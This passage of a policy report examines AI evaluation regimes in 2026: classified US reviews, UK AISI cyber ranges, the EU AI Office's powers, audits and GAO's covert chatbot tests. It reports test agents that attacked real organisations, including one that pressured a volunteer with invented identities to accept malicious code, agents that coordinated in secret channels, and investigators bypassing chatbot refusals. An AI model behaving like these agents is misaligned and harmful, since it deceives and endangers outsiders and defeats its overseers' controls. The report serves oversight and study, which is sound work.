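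She also wants set rules for how a review ends. After the 30 days, the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to stop it and gave reasons. The developer would get a written explanation, with secrets removed, and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. None of this would reveal a test question, so the arguments for secrecy don't apply to these proposals.

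#### One agency as author and examiner

A test can be flawed even if it stays secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts able to catch errors.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model is designated as covered if it completes at least 50. A model that would complete 55% of such tasks in the long run has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50 and avoiding designation. With 400 tasks and the same 50% pass mark, the chance falls to about 2%. The developer has no reason to complain about an error in its favor, and officials who see only the score may not notice it, but a statistician with access to the test design would.

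The federation proposes that the Department of Defense use *federally funded research and development centres* as assessors. These research bodies, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work for government sponsors under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in an existing scheme for approving cloud services.

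The federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. De Mooy reports that around 100 organisations already had early access to models by August, although nobody had published the grounds for choosing them. Public criteria would let a rural hospital or a water company find out whether it could apply.

The proposal for assessors would fix part of the problem. The centres are independent of AI developers but not of the Defense Department, which funds them and includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to report that the department's benchmark is flawed. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, and time is scarce in a 30-day review. But much of the checking could happen outside the review. Assessors could examine the tasks, the threshold and the scoring before any model arrives,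 and rerun a sample of old tests afterwards.

The assessors' reports would presumably be secret too, so the public would still have to take the result on trust. But trusting two bodies with different staff is better than trusting one.

### CAISI's halted reports and its independence

Within days of the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments, according to press accounts that both Hickok and De Mooy cite. Those reports might have provided a public counterpart to the NSA's secret tests. CAISI still published its draft guidance on measuring uplift in November.

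By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, found in November that the reports had not resumed.

The case for classifying a cyber benchmark does not obviously justify withholding results. CAISI had published results for years without releasing its private questions, and it could have continued to leave out whatever would help an attacker. Publication also exposed mistakes, such as the conflicting scores in the joint report on o1. A similar error in an unpublished report might mislead officials for months.

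With CAISI silent, the public has to rely more on developers' own accounts of the government's tests. Developers can be candid, as OpenAI was about its jailbreaks in 2025, but they decide what to include. UK AISI still publishes some results, including those of its simulated cyber attacks, so its access to new models has become more important to people outside Britain.

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left in April after four days, reportedly under pressure. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been CAISI's acting director.

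CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. This is very little for the number of companies and subjects it covers, and OpenAI was among those urging policymakers to give it more money and support. Developers have a reason to support their own examiner, since a company that has to submit its models anyway benefits from quick, competent testers.

Staff at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. The evidence for the arrangement is thin, and the Associated Press report gives no example of an altered finding. But such a change would be much harder to detect now that CAISI has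 halted publication of its methods and results, which readers could previously compare with a developer's figures or with UK AISI's.

On 4 October the president also announced a Super Intelligence Force, a new body above the agencies that will coordinate the government's work on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. That aim can conflict with testing when a bad result would delay an American product, and no law protects CAISI's findings from the people responsible for pursuing that aim.

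### The dispute over British access

The administration wanted to see new models first, which also affected UK AISI. When Axios asked in August who would count as a trusted partner, it was unclear whether any foreign government could (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the American government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico broke the story on 24 September, citing a senior official and another person familiar with the matter. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, so there is good evidence that it took place.

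The senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and described this as "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Executive Order 14409 has the same sequence, with the government's 30 days coming before any release to partners.

The request may explain why Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute that month. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was limiting the model to a set of American organisations and working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. The company declined to comment. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that his staff could still test some of the most capable models before release, according to Mint's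 *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Security is a real reason to let one government go first. Each extra copy of a powerful model, and each extra group with access to it, increases the chance of a leak. A government that learns of a dangerous hacking ability also needs time to fix its own systems before the knowledge spreads. But the September request treated UK AISI more like an outside customer than an established testing partner, even though it had tested American models for more than two years, often with their safeguards switched off, and the two governments had shared that work in 2024.

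The likely harm to safety depends on how long UK AISI has to wait. If a developer plans to launch six weeks after submitting a model, and the American review takes 30 days, UK AISI has 12 days left. That is enough time for automated tests and some tuning, but not for repeated rounds of attack and repair like those it did with OpenAI in 2025. An American test can replace some of this work, but a second team often finds different flaws, and CAISI has far less money to look for them.

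On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), repeated the report without immediate confirmation from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic. The British minister's announcement that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models is consistent with the report, but does not show whether American officials had to finish their own tests first.

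Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the reversal is only informal, the White House can undo it as easily as it made the original request.

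## Simulated cyber attacks and faults in the tests themselves in 2026

Since CAISI stopped publishing its findings in June, the best public evidence of what new models can do in a cyber attack has come from UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. UK AISI works on these ranges with a security company, another British agency and the developers. Models beat the ranges much sooner than UK AISI expected. In July 2026, agents in cyber tests run by UK AISI and by developers also attacked real organisations, because the testers had failed to confine them.

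### The Last Ones

Each hacking puzzle in the 2024 tests covered only a few skills. A real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do every step separately may still lose track of the whole attack. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, in which a model that already has access to a small company's network tries to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), these form nine milestones, which let testers score partial progress.

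In a brochure, the American security company SpecterOps (2026) quotes UK AISI crediting the company with designing and building the institute's earlier ranges. SpecterOps also builds ranges to train human professionals, so it had experience making networks that people find difficult.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack The Last Ones, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

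The score depends partly on how much computing the tester allows. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and reports that each doubling of computing added roughly the same amount of progress, with no levelling off. A model that fails within one limit might therefore succeed with a higher one.

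A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version was better at The Last Ones, but completing a range that the earlier version had failed to complete is stronger evidence of improvement. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI systems can do.

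Neither range had people watching for intruders, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models.

### How Zero Energy divided the work

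The next range, Zero Energy, was harder and took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review its security architecture. OpenAI supplied three models with their cyber safeguards off. UK AISI ran the tests and published the results, and the NCSC advised British organisations on how to respond to them.

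Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The model had to recover a stored form of the password for the research section's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. It started with no login details and received no hints.

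UK AISI's earlier cyber ranges contained a weak path that the builders had planted, but Zero Energy did not, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). This makes the test more realistic, because companies do not normally leave attackers a route through their networks on purpose. But if every model had failed, UK AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the range was impossible to solve.

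UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. OpenAI was therefore sharing unreleased models with the institute again, about a month after the White House reportedly dropped its objection. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
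| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the models' long-run success rates on this network start at about 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra.

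Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters because a model that only repeats known attacks should struggle on a network built to block them.

### What the result does and does not establish

An error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although UK AISI had intended them to break into outward-facing machines first. The models still had no login details, but they skipped part of the attack. The result shows what they can do once inside a network, and is much weaker evidence that they could get in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

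Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies partly on newsletters, reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the target and that UK AISI's own checks missed the router error. If that is right, the division of labour has a weak point. A design review can confirm that the planned network is secure, but somebody also has to check that the builders followed the plan.

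The error probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been OpenAI's best model a few months earlier, likely had the same head start and still failed every attempt.

The lack of human defenders is a more serious limit. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate an alarm or disconnect a compromised computer. A median run took more than 15 hours with the faster model and almost two days with the slower one. That could give staff at a well-run company time to notice and respond, but it might make no difference at a company where nobody checks the alerts over the weekend.

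A test of GPT-6 Astra by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber abilities, suggests that the missing defenders matter. The model succeeded in every simulated network attack in one set of challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. A range without a security team would show the gain in attack skill but not the lack of progress in evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". UK AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, but the two testers may define the word differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

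Other features of the range made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. The software lacked recent security updates, and UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well on simulated machines.

However, some differences from a real company could make Zero Energy harder to attack. It was small and tidy, with no forgotten old systems and no employees for an attacker to deceive. The models also worked without internet access or human guidance. UK AISI therefore considers the results a minimum, and Help Net Security notes that better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve them. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

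Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. A joint test needs this kind of judgement from a government agency, because a score on one simulated network is a poor guide to real networks unless someone knows how well defended they are.

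UK AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were at the "Critical" level for cyber security under OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI places a model at that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy resembles the second condition. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating when it launched the model, a few days after the test. Agreement from an outside tester makes the rating more credible, but does not show that the test influenced it.

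The clearest effect was on advice to defenders. Haigh told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours instead of days. He also cited UK AISI's estimate that models with public weights trail the best closed models by four to six months, and expected models about as capable as Astra to be available for download during 2027. If he is right, defenders cannot rely on OpenAI's safeguards for long.

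### How quickly hard tests run out

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models solved it the first time UK AISI tested them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The router error may account for part of the surprise, since the forecast was presumably about the network as designed. But CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that UK AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, and that progress still exceeded them.

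The institute's collection of smaller hacking tasks had reached its limit months earlier. UK AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends. The collection had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

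It did so with only 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI kept this low limit so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates were too high for the institute to calculate a time at all. Because of the limit, the published times understate what the models can do.

Zero Energy took five months to prepare. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it roughly doubles during a build of that length. A range that is to stay unsolved for a further year has to allow for 17 months of progress:

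2^(17/4.7) ≈ 12

The builders would thus have to aim for tasks about 12 times as long as the best model can manage when they start. This is a rough guide because the trend comes from short, separate tasks and may not hold for whole networks. But it suggests that if a team aims only slightly beyond the current best model, newer models are likely to catch up before the team finishes. The organisers of the DARPA speech tests also had to keep making their task harder, but they had years between versions.

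A range that every new model solves can still show that a new model is at least as capable as an earlier one, and time and cost can still distinguish models with perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, needed about 40% of the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did. But the range can no longer provide reassurance about the best models, because they all solve it and a model twice as dangerous would have the same success rate.

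The obvious next step is to add defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now probably need people who can detect and respond to attacks, because simpler settings have become too easy for models. They acknowledge that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might beat a weak team and lose to a strong one, so testers would need to use the same defenders or measure how good they are. Human defenders would also slow testing. UK AISI ran all 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but a security team would need to staff every attempt around the clock.

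The NSA's classified benchmark presumably faces the same problem, but outsiders cannot tell whether models have already exhausted it.

### Tests whose agents reached real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents in their cyber tests had acted against real organisations. The agents had a task to complete, and nobody had told them to attack outsiders. The table draws on The Indian Express, UK AISI's *Incident Report* and OpenAI's August report on its own incident.

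| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the isolation | OpenAI, for an internal test | A third party that supplied the test environments | UK AISI |
| What failed | Agents exploited flaws in the test environment | Misconfigured environments let models reach the internet | UK AISI had allowed internet access and did not monitor the runs closely enough |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Three organisations | An open-source software project and other outside parties |
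| How it came to light | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, which OpenAI traced to its agents | Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs | General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers |

As far as these accounts show, agent monitoring did not raise the alarm in any of the three cases. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face publicly disclosed that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause.

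Anthropic's three breaches amount to about one in every 47,000 runs. Staff who read a random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. At that scale, a developer needs software that checks every run, preferably while the run is in progress.

Outside test environments create another gap. A contractor that knows its own network may not know how capable the next model will be, and the developer may not have inspected that network. Unless a contract specifies who must check that the network is isolated before each new model arrives, each partner can reasonably assume that the other has done it. Anthropic paused the affected evaluations while it added safeguards.

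#### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI has published the fullest account of its own failure. It had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions in total outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. UK AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

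UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools; they had not broken out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was standard in its cyber tests. Both choices help testers measure what a capable attacker could do with a model, since such an attacker would have internet access and might get past the filters. But they also removed two of the barriers between the agents and the public. UK AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and said it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

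A mistake in the test also contributed. UK AISI had set up the instructions incorrectly in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no solution within the rules. This does not fully explain what happened, because agents in other runs behaved similarly with correct instructions. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

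Setup errors can make a score too low or too high. The faulty instructions in July could have made a capable model look weak, while the router error in Zero Energy made the models' task easier.

Mythos 5 appears to have gone out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate, because the runs influenced one another. Most of the activity came from one agent, which left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts it had left behind.

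OpenAI's agents also communicated with one another during its cyber tests. They left messages in an internal database and, after researchers removed that channel, reportedly found another way to exchange information, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. This contact is a problem for measurement as well as safety, because the runs are no longer independent and many successes may come from agents copying a single discovery.

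UK AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the situation was fictional. An agent that thinks the whole internet is part of the test has made a dangerous mistake, but one that knowingly deceives a stranger to finish a task is more worrying to release, even if the difference matters little to the people affected.

### Responses in October 2026

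UK AISI stopped the affected evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then promised tighter control of internet access in its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and extra checks that tasks are set up correctly. It also began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour.

In October, UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that UK AISI and the NCSC would work with a government department on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. He also said that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK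 Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Near misses are worth reporting because an agent that one alert volunteer stopped could succeed against another.

Four days after Narayan's speech, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the document covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls or policies, including implicit ones. Such an incident originates in the AI system, unlike an ordinary cyber security incident, which targets a computer system.

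UK AISI's incident appears to fit this definition. The institute had never told the agents to avoid outsiders, but the policy can be implicit. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an adversary directed the agent to take it, for example through hidden text on a web page. An agent that follows a message left by another agent, as happened in July, seems to fall somewhere between instructed and uninstructed.

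Several of the practices address faults that the summer's incidents exposed:

- Operators should expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors, and should allow them to reach only an approved list of addresses through a monitored gateway.
- They should monitor the model, the harness, the computer and the network, and make sure that agents cannot interfere with the monitors.
- After an incident, they should investigate similar agents, and ask people and models from a different family to check the main facts.
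- Before restarting, they should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did.

The replay is useful because it tests whether a repair prevents a known failure. It cannot show whether the controls would stop a model that took a different route, and a more capable model may look for one. The agencies also warn that developers recovering from an incident in training should not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, a developer that simply trained a model on records of its detected misbehaviour might teach it to evade the monitor rather than to stop misbehaving.

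Operators may also report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA, in addition to any reports the law requires. Although the practices are voluntary, the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That could give the practices some force in lawsuits and contracts without new legislation.

UK AISI changed its methods before it ran Zero Energy in November. It switched off internet access and, CursDeGuvernare reports, monitored the agents separately to keep them within the limits of the test. But the extra checks it had promised after July did not prevent the router error.

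## Partnerships compared with legal powers, audits and independent tests, 2025 and 2026

A government can find out how dangerous an AI model is without working with the developer. It can pass a law that compels access, make companies hire auditors, attack the product through an ordinary customer account, or leave the testing to the industry. A partnership is worth having only if it does better than these alternatives, and by late 2026 most of the alternatives had a short track record.

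### The European Union's legal powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate and attack their own models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and sabotage.

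The Office can check whether a developer has done this in stages:

1. It requests documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission's scientific panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. For that evaluation it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
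4. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the first stage as the foundation, because the Office cannot judge a company's compliance without knowing what its models can do and how it trained them. The second stage is for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

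The Commission has since adopted detailed rules for these evaluations, published on EUR-Lex as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Under the consultation draft, each demand for access had to specify what the developer must provide, by what technical means and on what conditions. Demands could cover the model's weights and the computers that host it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Such access would go well beyond sending prompts to a company's server, the arrangement the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about in 2024.

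The European duties on systemic risk also apply to developers who release models under an open licence, Arab 48 reports, whereas the White House excluded open models from its review. The Commission can act at any point in a model's life, while the American review is limited to the weeks before release.

#### The first requests for information

In August 2026 the Office used these powers for the first time, to request information from GPAI providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that they came only a few weeks after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

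Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first, on safety and security, asked developers about outside evaluations of their models and monitoring after release. The second, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 instead gives the figure of 30 for the safety requests. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right. If so, the number of developers that had to answer questions about safety is not public. The Commission has not named these developers, though its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models.

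It is unclear how far the requests bind developers. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and Lawfare warns of fines for companies that fail to respond, but Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the Office supervises directly, a company may ignore a simple request and is liable only if it answers with false or misleading information. The distinction matters only if a company declines to reply, and by October the Commission was already reviewing replies. In November it also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

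So far these are only written questions. The answers can show that a company ran a test and what it concluded, but not whether a better test would have found more. The regulator can run that better test only after an insufficient answer or an alert from the panel, and either takes time. UK AISI finished its Zero Energy runs with GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, shortly before OpenAI released the model. A regulator that must first wait for answers or an alert will usually test a model after its release. The European procedure is therefore better suited to investigating a developer that is hiding something than to routine checks before launch.

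#### What a legal demand can obtain

The European AI Office could use its legal powers to obtain some of the advice on elicitation that testers have so far got through voluntary cooperation. It could ask a developer in writing which settings it used in its own tests, how much computing power it allowed and what score it obtained. A developer that left out its best configuration would risk a fine for an incomplete answer. The Office could then try to reproduce the score, and a result far below the developer's would show that the Office's own testers had done something wrong.

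That would reveal what the developer already knows, but it would not make engineers spend another week looking for something better. The daily and weekly conversations between the companies and the institutes in 2025 made that extra work possible.

In practice the EU also relies on cooperation. Independent experts drafted its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, after consulting companies and others. Signing is voluntary. Companies can use the Code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, but it does not replace them. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

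Under the Code, signatories should both test models that pose systemic risk and have qualified outside evaluators test them. Exceptions include cases where a new model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or where a company looked early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The second exception is sensible while qualified testers are scarce, but companies could start to use it routinely. The August requests covered outside evaluations, so the Office has a way to find out how often companies rely on this exception.

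The Commission is also buying evaluation tools from outside suppliers. It has the legal right to test a model, but somebody still has to write the tasks, build the test harness and find people who can tell a dangerous answer from a merely alarming one. Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen pointed to the advice of the 60-member scientific panel, and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take. A panel of academics can supply much of the expertise, but it is less likely to have the secret knowledge of weapons that made the American nuclear classifier possible.

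### Audits

An audit usually examines a company more than a model. The auditor checks a developer's records against its promises, such as a promise to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. This can expose a test that the company skipped or cut short, which someone with access only to the model would never notice. An auditor is less likely to notice that a test was too easy, unless the auditor could have built a harder one.

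Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, and California law provides for a register of auditors, which can keep out firms that lack the skills. But annual audits will have difficulty keeping up with new releases. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between June and November 2026, so an annual auditor would spend much of the time on models that customers had stopped using. Auditing those models is still useful if the same faults in a company's procedures recur from one model to the next.

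Federal arrangements are voluntary. Leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could see a test being set up badly and say so the same day, an advantage over an annual auditor or an institute with a week's access. But an evaluator who works daily with a company's engineers, and depends on the company for a desk and a pass, may find it harder to write a damaging report about them.

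#### What medicine knows about sponsors

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Medicine has measured a similar influence by comparing drug and device studies that manufacturers paid for with studies that they did not. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers on the subject in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They used the risk ratio:

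risk ratio = share of sponsored studies with a favourable result / share of other studies with a favourable result

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that a treatment worked. If 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured the treatment, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. They did not score worse on the standard checks of method, such as whether patients were allocated at random. Sponsors probably influenced decisions that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving a trial with unfavourable results unpublished. Part of the difference may not be due to bias, because companies have reason to pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work.

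A developer can make the same decisions in an AI evaluation, choosing the harm to test, the comparison model and the results to publish. Each choice can be defensible even if together they make the product look better than it is. The analogy supports the view that reviewers need to consider who chose the question as well as check the evaluator's method.

Evidence from drug trials is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Drug companies want to show that a treatment works, and in these studies that meant a high score. AI developers' incentives differ between biology and cyber security, so their influence would push test results in different directions. The closest equivalent to a dangerous-capability test is a drug trial's findings on side effects, where the evidence on sponsorship is weakest. The Cochrane ratio there was 1.37, but the 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the data are compatible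 with sponsors reporting considerably more harm than others or considerably less.

A joint test also doesn't fit either of the review's groups. When CAISI or UK AISI tests a model, the government pays its own staff, and the developer's influence over them comes from its power to refuse access next time. That influence may be weaker or stronger than a fee's, and evidence from drug trials cannot show which.

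### The covert tests of 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending and policy for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without telling their makers. It published the results in November. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to find out how criminals or terrorists could misuse commercial AI.

#### Design

GAO used surveys and web traffic data to choose four popular American products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an attacker wants to kill many people with a bomb, and the other two to a scenario in which an attacker wants to cause economic damage by attacking the electrical grid. The investigators posed as customers with paid accounts in the United States.

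All four products at first refused requests, deleted information or suspended an account. The investigators bypassed these measures with common techniques, and within 12 hours each product had supplied usable information on a target and a method. The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the auditors then assessed the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable.

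One plan put roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press report. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event. For safety, GAO changed some of its checks and did not try out every instruction. It assessed whether the information would help a planner, not whether an attack would succeed.

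#### What the companies objected to

Anthropic mainly objected that GAO had not measured uplift, because it had no comparison group of people planning the same attack with a search engine. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

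This reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary, which describes the information as nothing new and says the danger is that chatbots can turn it into a plan within hours "rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured only one side of that comparison, and they combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. GAO pointed to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had supplied information that an attacker could use.

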